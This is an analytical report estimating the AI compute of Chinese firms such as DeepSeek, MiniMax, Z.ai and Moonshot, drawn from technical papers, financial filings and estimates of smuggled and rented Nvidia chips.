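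Engineers at the large companies publish papers on how they train and serve models, and these papers sometimes give exact chip counts. The counts are more reliable than leaks because the engineers ran the systems they describe. But each count covers only a single cluster or service.

The 2024 paper "MegaScale", by researchers at ByteDance and Peking University, describes a training system of the same name. The researchers used it to train a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs at once, reaching 55.2% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed. The GPUs were from the Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and A800, and were together equivalent to about 3,900 H100s.

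An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, distinguished three kinds of "10,000-GPU cluster" in China, according to ChinaTalk. In what she called a fake cluster, the chips sit in several data centres. In a pseudo cluster, they share a building but work on separate models. Only a true cluster can train one model on all its chips, which requires fast networks and software that copes with frequent hardware failures. MegaScale ran on a true cluster, which proves more than a report that a company owns 10,000 GPUs.

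The paper also shows that ByteDance had at least 12,288 GPUs at the time, but it doesn't give a maximum. ByteDance could have had several clusters of that size, and it needed other chips to run its apps. The minimum is about 5% of the 230,000 chips that Omdia estimated the company had ordered in 2024 alone, so the paper neither confirms nor contradicts that estimate.

Alibaba's best-known figures of this kind come from a 2025 paper on Aegaeon, a scheduler for its cloud. Alibaba offers customers many models, and most requests go to a few of them. If each of the others has its own GPUs, those GPUs sit idle much of the time. Aegaeon lets several models share a GPU and can switch between them after any token, without waiting for one model to finish its answer. In a test on Alibaba's model marketplace, it cut the number of GPUs needed by 82%, from 1,192 to 213.

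The test shows that Alibaba had at least 1,192 GPUs serving this group of models. These were H20s, equivalent to about 180 H100s, and made up a very small part of any plausible estimate of its fleet. Sharing would free far fewer of Alibaba's other chips, because popular models already keep their GPUs busy and training jobs do not leave the same idle time. Alibaba still had the 979 GPUs that Aegaeon freed and could use them for other work.

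## High-Flyer and DeepSeek: documented clusters and disputed totals

DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, have published exact chip counts for several of their systems. These counts cover about 10,000 A100s and at least 2,048 H800s. Outside estimates of the two companies' combined holdings reach 60,000 chips. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a single cluster with all the chips the two companies can use.

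### High-Flyer's A100s

High-Flyer's cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, had 10,000 A100s, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper by the engineers who ran it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for SemiAnalysis, date the purchase to 2021. That fits a Financial Times report, cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, that the fund had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

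High-Flyer therefore bought these chips before the first export controls. Epoch AI's national total starts in 2022, so it leaves out any of them delivered in 2021.

At the usual conversion factor, 10,000 A100s are equivalent to 3,150 H100s. High-Flyer saved money by using plug-in cards instead of Nvidia's eight-chip servers. Its engineers report that the cluster reached 80% of those servers' performance on less than 60% of the power, so its practical capacity may be closer to 2,500 H100 equivalents. Chips from 2021 are now about five years old, near the end of the lifespan that Epoch AI assumes, and High-Flyer does not appear to have said how many still run.

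### What DeepSeek has published about its H800s

DeepSeek trained V3, the model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). One GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, so the length of the run follows directly:

2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 chips = 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

This establishes the size of only one cluster over two months, not whether DeepSeek had others at the time. The report says its cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, as Heise's *DeepSeek* points out. CSIS's *DeepSeek* puts those trial runs in the hundreds and adds that the figure also excludes the chips needed to serve users.

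The cluster was small for a leading model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Meta used about eight times as many GPUs to train Llama 3 405B. But the number is plausible. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), Will DePue estimates that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, based on V3's size and the amount of training data. The calculation presumably relies on DeepSeek's account of the data, so it shows only that the company's figures are consistent with each other.

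DeepSeek reported in a 2025 Nature article that it used 512 H800s for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek did not disclose R1's computing power because the number would reveal a larger fleet. The reported cluster is a quarter the size of V3's, which does not support that suspicion, although the preparatory work may have used more chips.

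DeepSeek also reported in early 2025 that it served V3 and R1 on an average of about 227 eight-chip machines, or about 1,816 H800s. In its layout, described in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), four machines work together to process users' prompts and another 18 to generate the answers, so the smallest complete installation has 176 chips.

Adding the three H800 figures could count the same chips more than once, because DeepSeek could have used them for training in 2024 and for serving in 2025. The company needed between 2,048 H800s, if the three groups overlapped completely, and about 4,400, if they were all separate. Including High-Flyer's A100s, the documented chips total 5,200 to 7,500 H100e. The true total could be far higher, because neither company has published a full inventory.

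### SemiAnalysis's estimate of January 2025

The best-known outside estimate is much larger. On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They also said DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips, kept them in several places, and used them for both trading and AI.

Heise gives the full breakdown, in which the other 30,000 Hoppers are H20s and the older A100s bring the total to 60,000. The conversion to H100e changes the picture considerably:

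| Chip | Number | H100e | Lawful sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,150 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | From February 2024 |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,650 | |

The 50,000 Hoppers have the arithmetic power of about 24,500 H100s. H20s make up 60% of the chips but supply only 18% of that power.

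It is not entirely clear that DeepSeek had received the H20s. Patel and colleagues wrote that the company had access to the Hoppers, but also that it had orders for "many more" H20s. If all 30,000 H20s were still on order, the total would fall to 30,000 chips but still be about 23,000 H100e. The H800s and H100s therefore matter much more to the estimate than the H20s.

SemiAnalysis did not publish its evidence. It referred readers to its Accelerator Model, a paid product, for details. The article does put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, which looks like a separate check. But the same number can be rebuilt from the chip counts:

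- 30,000 H20s at $12,200 each cost $366 million.
- 20,000 H800s and H100s at $30,000 each cost $600 million.
- 10,000 A100s at $10,000 each, the price that Chinese buyers paid for A800s, cost $100 million.

The chips alone come to $1.07 billion. If servers and networking added 50%, the total would be $1.6 billion. SemiAnalysis probably calculated its spending estimate from its chip counts, in which case the estimate is not independent evidence for them.

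Patel and colleagues said they were "confident" only that hardware spending was well above $500 million. At the same prices, $500 million would buy High-Flyer's A100 cluster and about 7,800 H800s, or 10,900 H100e in all. That amount is also closer to DeepSeek's known funding. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports a US congressional finding that High-Flyer initially invested at least $420 million in DeepSeek. The larger sum is still possible, because High-Flyer could have bought chips itself.

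A total of 30,000 H20s is plausible given national sales, since it would be about 3% of the H20s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2024. The 10,000 H800s are harder to reconcile with sales figures, because they would account for nearly all of the 11,000 that Omdia's and Epoch AI's figures leave for ByteDance, DeepSeek and every other buyer. But Omdia's and Epoch AI's figures are not very consistent with each other, so this is only weak evidence against SemiAnalysis's number.

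The 10,000 H100s are the most disputed part, because Nvidia could not lawfully sell them to China. Heise describes them as grey-market chips. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Both statements could be true, since DeepSeek could have had H100s without using them for the models Nvidia reviewed. Neither the official nor Nvidia published the underlying evidence.

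### How 50,000 Hoppers became 50,000 H100s

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American training-data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. He does not seem to have given a source. Heise suggested that Wang might have misunderstood an estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips of all kinds.

This is the most likely explanation. Wang cannot have taken the number from *DeepSeek Debates*, which came out later and warned against the mistake, but SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months by then. The mistake roughly doubled the implied computing power, from 24,500 to 50,000 H100e. It also changed the implied fleet from mostly chips that Nvidia had designed for China to entirely banned chips.

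Some coverage made this confusion more likely. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* put Wang's number in its headline and described the Hopper range as consisting of the H100 and H200. A reader who believed this would naturally take "50,000 Hoppers" to mean full-speed chips.

In April 2025 the U.S. House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. The press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". This figure matches SemiAnalysis's, which CyberScoop cites in its article on the report, so it should not count as a second estimate.

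The press release also linked all of the chips to the development of DeepSeek, whereas SemiAnalysis had described them as chips that two companies could use for any purpose, including trading. The final training run for V3 used only 2,048 chips, or about 3% of 60,000.

The committee added that the chips might have been obtained by getting around export controls. In SemiAnalysis's breakdown, that would apply most clearly to the 10,000 H100s, because Nvidia had been free to sell each of the other models to China at some point. The Institute for Progress (IFP) likewise says that the vast majority of the chips used for V3 and R1 were H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold freely to Chinese companies.

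The committee also asked Nvidia for its records on DeepSeek. In a letter to the US commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted Nvidia's internal reporting that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for its full training. That sentence matches one in the abstract of DeepSeek's own paper word for word, so Nvidia's staff probably copied it, which weakens it as confirmation. The letter does show that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, so they may have known more about its hardware than most outsiders. The quoted passages do not give the size of DeepSeek's fleet.

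### A training run, a company and a group

The figures of 2,048 and 60,000 chips could both be right, because 2,048 is the size of one cluster during one job and 60,000 is an estimate of all the chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use. DeepSeek's own total is somewhere in between, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of it.

CyberScoop reports that High-Flyer and DeepSeek are legally separate, but Liang Wenfeng runs High-Flyer and controls DeepSeek through a partnership in which he holds the majority. Claims Journal (2025), an insurance news site, quotes the House committee describing the two as an "integrated ecosystem". It is safer to count their chips as one group's, because an analyst who credited the A100s to High-Flyer and then added 60,000 chips for DeepSeek would count those A100s twice.

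### Claims about Blackwell chips

More recent reports concern Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwells. According to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the report cited unnamed sources who said that data centres in other countries had installed the chips and passed an inspection before the equipment was taken apart and shipped to China. The Decoder adds that the smugglers preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to move.

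China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of it, and that DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia's position had shifted a year later, when Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang was speaking about China in general, so his statement does not confirm the report about DeepSeek.

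A senior US official made a similar claim about DeepSeek in February 2026, in a Reuters story that Arab News carried. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in its Inner Mongolia data centre. The official gave no number of chips and would not say how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

DePue's analysis is the first published technical evidence. Developers start training by filling a model with random numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of that pattern remain in the finished model. DePue found that V3 matched the Hopper generation, which is consistent with DeepSeek's account, although the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100. Two models that DeepSeek released in April 2026 matched Blackwell chips instead. V4-Flash matched the B200 or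 B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300.

The method's results matched the developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware was publicly known. DePue also reproduced the V4-Flash pattern on a real Blackwell chip and ruled out AMD hardware, the only alternative he had identified. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. But the method identifies only the chips on which DeepSeek created the starting numbers, and training could have continued on others.

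If DeepSeek trained on the same hardware, DePue estimates that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 chips and V4-Pro 2,000 to 2,500. These estimates are rough, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000 for V4-Pro. They are consistent with The Information's "thousands", but they are again for the chips used in training runs, not all the chips DeepSeek holds.

A GB200 has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so even a cluster of 2,000 to 2,500 GB200s would provide 5,000 to 6,250 H100e. That is roughly as much as all the A100s and H800s that High-Flyer and DeepSeek have documented.

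DePue's method cannot show where the chips were or who owned them. The V4-Flash result fits The Information's account of smuggled eight-chip servers, since Nvidia sells the B200 in that form. The V4-Pro result fits it less well, because Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in racks of 72 chips. DeepSeek may have rented those racks abroad, in which case they would not be part of its fleet.

### Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia

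DeepSeek is also turning to Huawei. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had announced partnerships with Huawei but had done very little with its Ascend chips. By September 2026, DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plans cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

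That is more than two and a half times SemiAnalysis's total for DeepSeek and High-Flyer, but it is a plan for chips from another maker. Those chips would also be in Inner Mongolia, where the US official placed DeepSeek's Blackwells. A report of how many chips DeepSeek has there would therefore be weak evidence about its Nvidia fleet unless it named the models.

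## Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun: accounts, job advertisements and rented clusters

A startup can train large models while owning almost no chips. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and no meaningful amount of other computing equipment, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which examines the documents that Z.ai and MiniMax published before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's fleet is close to zero under Epoch AI's ownership rule, although the company spent about $167 million on cloud services in 2024.

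The useful evidence for the startups is how much they spend on computing and how many chips they used for particular jobs. Z.ai and MiniMax publish accounts, but Moonshot was still preparing to list in late 2026, and much less is known about its spending.

### From MiniMax's cloud bill to a number of chips

MiniMax reports its cloud spending in two parts. In 2024 it spent $140.6 million on training and related experiments and $26.0 million on inference, meaning running its models for users, according to MiniMax's listing document. An average number of rented chips follows from the total:

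average chips rented = year's bill ÷ price per GPU-hour ÷ 8,760 hours

MiniMax has given a guide to the price. In its 2025 technical report on a model called MiniMax-M1, it put the rental cost of 512 H800s for three weeks at $534,700, or $2.07 per GPU-hour. At a round $2, the 2024 bill converts as follows:

$166.6 million ÷ $2 ÷ 8,760 = about 9,500 chips

This figure is an average over the year, and MiniMax may have rented far fewer chips in January than in December. The calculation also assumes that the whole bill was for AI chips. If a tenth of it was for storage, ordinary processors and data transfer, the result falls to about 8,600.

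The price and the type of chip matter more. The table applies other assumptions to the same bill. The prices for the A800 and H20 are only illustrative.

| Chip rented | Assumed price per hour | Average number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | $1.50 | 12,700 | 12,700 |
| H800 | $2.00 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| H800 | $3.00 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| A800 | $1.00 | 19,000 | 6,000 |
| H20 | $1.00 | 19,000 | 2,800 |

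If MiniMax had rented only H20s at $1, it would have had twice as many chips as with H800s at $2, but less than a third of the arithmetic power. It probably rented a mixture.

The method is better at showing growth, provided that prices and the mix of chips did not change much. At $2 per chip per hour, it gives MiniMax an average of about 2,900 chips in 2023. The company's cloud bill for the first nine months of 2025 was $180.4 million, which at the same rate over 6,552 hours gives about 13,800 chips.

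The estimate for early 2026 needs more guesswork. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $116.6 million and gross profit of $20.8 million, so its cost of sales was $95.8 million. MiniMax also spent $296.9 million on research and development. If cloud services made up 93% of cost of sales and 79% of research and development spending, as in 2025, MiniMax spent about $323 million on them in those six months.

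At $2 per hour, that money would rent about 37,000 chips. But MiniMax may have moved to newer, more expensive chips. The B300, a Blackwell chip, rented for $7.19 per hour in November 2026, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, the same money would rent about 10,300 chips, with the arithmetic power of more than 20,000 H100s.

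### Whose chips MiniMax rents

MiniMax's listing document identifies its suppliers only by letters. ChinaTalk found that five of MiniMax's cloud suppliers were Chinese, two were based in Singapore and one was incorporated in both countries. A Singaporean supplier may have its chips in Singapore, Malaysia or elsewhere, so where the suppliers are based does not establish how much of MiniMax's computing took place outside China.

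Alibaba is both a shareholder in MiniMax and one of its suppliers. MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba Cloud rose from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. MiniMax's listing document gives a slightly lower figure of $54.9 million for its largest supplier, so the two figures cannot cover exactly the same purchases. Both suggest that Alibaba provided nearly a third of MiniMax's cloud services.

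At $2 per hour, Alibaba's share comes to between 4,200 and 4,500 chips, which belong in Alibaba's fleet.

### Z.ai's move from equipment to services

Z.ai used to rely more on its own equipment. ChinaTalk found that some of the company's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 were from computing hardware suppliers. By 2025, its five largest suppliers were all cloud providers.

Z.ai's capital expenditure is a misleading guide to its computing power. In 2024 the company mainly leased equipment, which it counted as capital expenditure, but in 2025 it mainly bought computing as a service, which it counted as a running cost. Its capital expenditure fell 84%, from 462.3 million yuan in 2024 to 74.7 million in 2025, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Z.ai's registered name. Its fees to outside computing suppliers rose over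 the same period.

Z.ai had property and equipment worth 656 million yuan, or about $94 million, at the end of 2025. If all of it were Nvidia servers, at $40,000 per installed chip, Z.ai would have owned about 2,300 chips. The number could be higher if some of the chips were older, because the accounts give values after depreciation. Any office equipment or other makers' chips included in the total would make it lower.

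The rented part is much larger. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Z.ai spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, of which 1.15 billion went to computing service fees. That is about $160 million, enough to rent an average of 18,400 H800s over the six months at $2 per hour each.

Some of these chips may not have been Nvidia's, and the accounts do not break down the fees by chipmaker. Z.ai has put much effort into running its models on Chinese chips, and says its GLM models run about as efficiently on them as on leading foreign chips.

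In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American technology. Z.ai told investors that this had done it no material harm because since the start of 2022 it had not relied on any item covered by US export rules. Yet its GLM-130B model was trained in 2022 on 96 servers with eight A100s each, or 768 chips. The statement may therefore cover only what Z.ai itself bought, and not the chips in its suppliers' data centres.

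By early 2026 Z.ai was short of computing power. Knowledge Atlas Technology, the company behind Z.ai, told shareholders that demand had exceeded supply since February and that it had raised the price of access to its models by 83% since the end of 2025. The price rise is evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show how many chips the company has.

### Clusters that the startups have described

The startups' technical reports sometimes give the size of a cluster. MiniMax wrote in its January 2025 report on the MiniMax-01 models that the number of H800s it used to train them varied between about 1,500 and 2,500. That is 16% to 26% of the 9,500 chips estimated from its 2024 bill. The rest of the money presumably paid for experiments, video and speech models, and serving users, unless MiniMax's average price was well above $2.

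MiniMax used an even smaller group of chips for MiniMax-M1: 512 H800s, less than 4% of the 2025 average. It used them only for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. Like the figure of 2,048 H800s for DeepSeek, this is the number of chips used for a single job.

Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 lists the training chips, again H800s, but not how many were used. The training system could run on any multiple of 32 eight-chip servers, so the smallest possible cluster had 256 chips. Training a model with a trillion parameters almost certainly required many times more. In an online Q&A in November 2025, Moonshot's staff confirmed they used H800s and said American competitors had more chips.

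"DistTrain", a 2024 paper by researchers at Peking University and StepFun, describes a test in which they used 1,172 GPUs to train a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The training reached 54.7% of the chips' theoretical speed. StepFun therefore had access to at least 1,172 GPUs that year, but this one test is too old and too narrow to support an estimate of what it uses in 2026.

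### Epoch AI's study of job postings

Job advertisements can give clues about hardware that a company doesn't disclose, because they list the skills applicants need. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. The three Epoch AI researchers collected the openings from the companies' careers sites in June 2026 and looked for references to chips, software and data centres.

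They concluded that the companies still relied on Nvidia. Their clearest example was a ByteDance posting for an engineer to speed up the company's inference system using Nvidia's CUDA programming software and a second Nvidia product that works only with Nvidia GPUs. Another ByteDance posting gave priority to applicants who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or Cambricon's chips. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips.

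GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, probably between a tenth and a hundredth as many as Z.ai's largest models. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the long first stage of training large models, called pre-training. If they are right, it is reasonable to convert a startup's training bill into a number of chips at Nvidia prices, but riskier to do the same with its inference bill.

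The postings also show startups planning to own more of their computing power. Moonshot was hiring people to buy cloud services, procure data centres and coordinate the two. MiniMax sought engineers to help build its own data centres only months after telling investors it relied on other companies' clusters. If it does so, a count of the chips it owns will become more useful.

Job postings are evidence of what a company uses or wants to use, but not of how much. An advertisement for a CUDA engineer could come from a company with 1,000 Nvidia chips or 100,000. A data-centre vacancy may be for a site that will not open for years, or one that will house Chinese chips. The researchers also looked for signs of foreign cloud services in the postings and found none, but Reuters has reported that some startups depend on them, so a technology's absence from the postings is weak evidence that companies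 don't use it.

### Moonshot's reported rental contracts

According to financing documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

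Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the contract would cover 256 B300s, or roughly 600 H100e. That is a small number for a company whose Kimi K3 is among China's strongest models.

Bloomberg estimated that the price was about 350% above the going rate in the United States. Someone who knew only the $64.8 million and assumed a one-year contract at $7.19 per chip per hour would infer about 1,030 chips, four times the real number. Dividing a bill by the normal market price can therefore greatly overstate how many chips a company rents if it pays a premium for banned ones.

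Moonshot also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, but dropped it after Washington announced its new rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the B300 price, that sum would have rented about 2,400 chips for one year or 800 for three. None of these chips should count towards what Moonshot uses now.

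Nobody appears to have published a credible total for Moonshot. The two deals cannot be added up to produce a total, because Moonshot denies one and abandoned the other, and its remaining contracts are not public.

### How much the startups depend on chips abroad

Reuters reported in late November 2026 that the new rule could slow both Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that that gap could stretch to a year or more if the company lost its overseas computing power entirely, according to The Business Times.

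If the pace of releases depended only on computing power, and the interval between them doubled, about half of Moonshot's computing power would have been abroad. This inference is crude, because Moonshot may use its foreign chips mainly for training, in which case they could limit the pace of releases even if they were less than half of the total. Its staff may also have been describing a worst case.

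The evidence on Z.ai is less direct. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, so it is very unlikely to have caused the original delay, but the same source said the rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

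That warning suggests that Z.ai uses chips abroad, although ChinaTalk found only Chinese companies among the cloud suppliers Z.ai disclosed. Z.ai may have begun renting from foreign companies after the period the disclosures cover. Its Chinese suppliers may also have provided chips in their own overseas data centres, in which case a supplier's nationality would not reliably show where a startup trains its models.

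## Smuggled and rented chips that official sales leave out

Official sales figures leave out the Nvidia chips that smugglers have brought into mainland China and those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that these add up to about 1.5 million H100e, more than three times the computing power of all the chips Nvidia officially sold to China. The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are both much less certain than the sales figures, and the public evidence connects only a few of the chips to a particular company.

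### Three estimates of smuggled chips

The earliest of the three main estimates is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

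Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the ranges behind this estimate as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. The geometric means are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, or 117,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million.

Press reports offer some evidence for the number of sellers. Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops the following month. Sales per seller are harder to estimate. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described a single order of 2,000.

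ChinaTalk extended the CNAS work to 2025 with its own simulation, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e and a range of 176,000 to 565,000. The simulation accounted for the arrival of Blackwell chips, the H20 ban, and a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally in one quarter.

ChinaTalk raised its median estimate by 30%, from 240,000, in response to a single indictment. US prosecutors had charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

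ChinaTalk estimates a total of 452,000 H100e for the two years. This is probably slightly too high given its inputs, because it counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 as an H100, although CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based this number on two estimates. One starts from chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and comes to about 530,000 H100e. The other counts sellers, following the CNAS method, adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a reseller, and comes to about 700,000.

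The combined median is closer to 700,000 even though Epoch AI gives more weight to the evidence on diverted chips. Both estimates allow for a small chance of very high values, and averaging random draws from two such distributions raises the median. An estimate based only on the alleged diversions would be a fifth lower.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Sellers × chips per seller | CNAS result for 2024, plus a simulation for 2025 | Alleged diversions scaled up for undetected ones, blended with sellers × chips per seller |
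| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | Uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | Not covered | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | Not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | Not covered | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total for both years is about 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 47% higher in H100e. Roughly half of the gap in computing power therefore comes from different assumptions about the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that Blackwells made up about half of the 2025 total, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

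The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result and Epoch AI took its range for sales per seller from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three are wrong in the same direction. None covers 2026.

### Why the alleged cases are neither a floor nor a ceiling

Epoch AI also lists the cases of diverted or missing chips that prosecutors and journalists have described. They total about 282,000 H100e, which Epoch AI rounds to almost 300,000. The Supermicro case involves about 141,000 and the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, about 111,000. Together they make up nearly nine tenths of the total.

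The true amount in these cases could be lower, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers, about a fifth, reached China, although they also allege that most of the rest went there.

The Megaspeed figure is weaker. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, or Nvidia's staff may have overlooked some that were running in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed sells computing power from data centres in that region to Chinese companies, so any overlooked chips may belong in the estimate of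 rented chips instead. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100e.

The list includes only detected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that reporters and investigators have detected about 25% of the diverted computing power, with a range from 10% to 80%. It chose these figures partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured a detection rate for chips.

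A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this assumption:

smuggled = alleged × share reported accurately × share that reached China ÷ share detected

Epoch AI's median for accuracy is 80%. If 60% of the chips reached China (a value chosen here only for illustration), the alleged cases shrink to 282,000 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 135,000 H100e. The total is then:

- 169,000 H100e if investigators detected 80% of smuggling
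- 541,000 if they detected 25%
- 1.35 million if they detected 10%

These results are close to Epoch AI's estimate based on diverted chips, which has a median of 530,000 and ranges from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about detection is enough by itself to explain most of that range.

Epoch AI writes that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000. That is slightly stronger than its model supports, because the model's interval starts at 290,000 and there is about a one in twenty chance that the total is below that.

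### Estimates of rented chips

Renting chips abroad was lawful because the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Owning chips abroad was harder than renting them, because a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a licence to receive restricted chips since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement makes it more likely that the 85 billion yuan ByteDance reportedly spent on Nvidia chips in 2025 included rent.

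ChinaTalk's median estimate for remotely used chips is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The simulation uses a range for each known or suspected project. ByteDance's use of Oracle's chips in Johor, Malaysia, is the largest project, and others include Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia. The ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia come from tender documents and other reports.

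ChinaTalk then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is a guess, because none of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) uses a different calculation, which gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what the leading American AI labs use leaves 11 million. Further deductions reduce this to 9 million.

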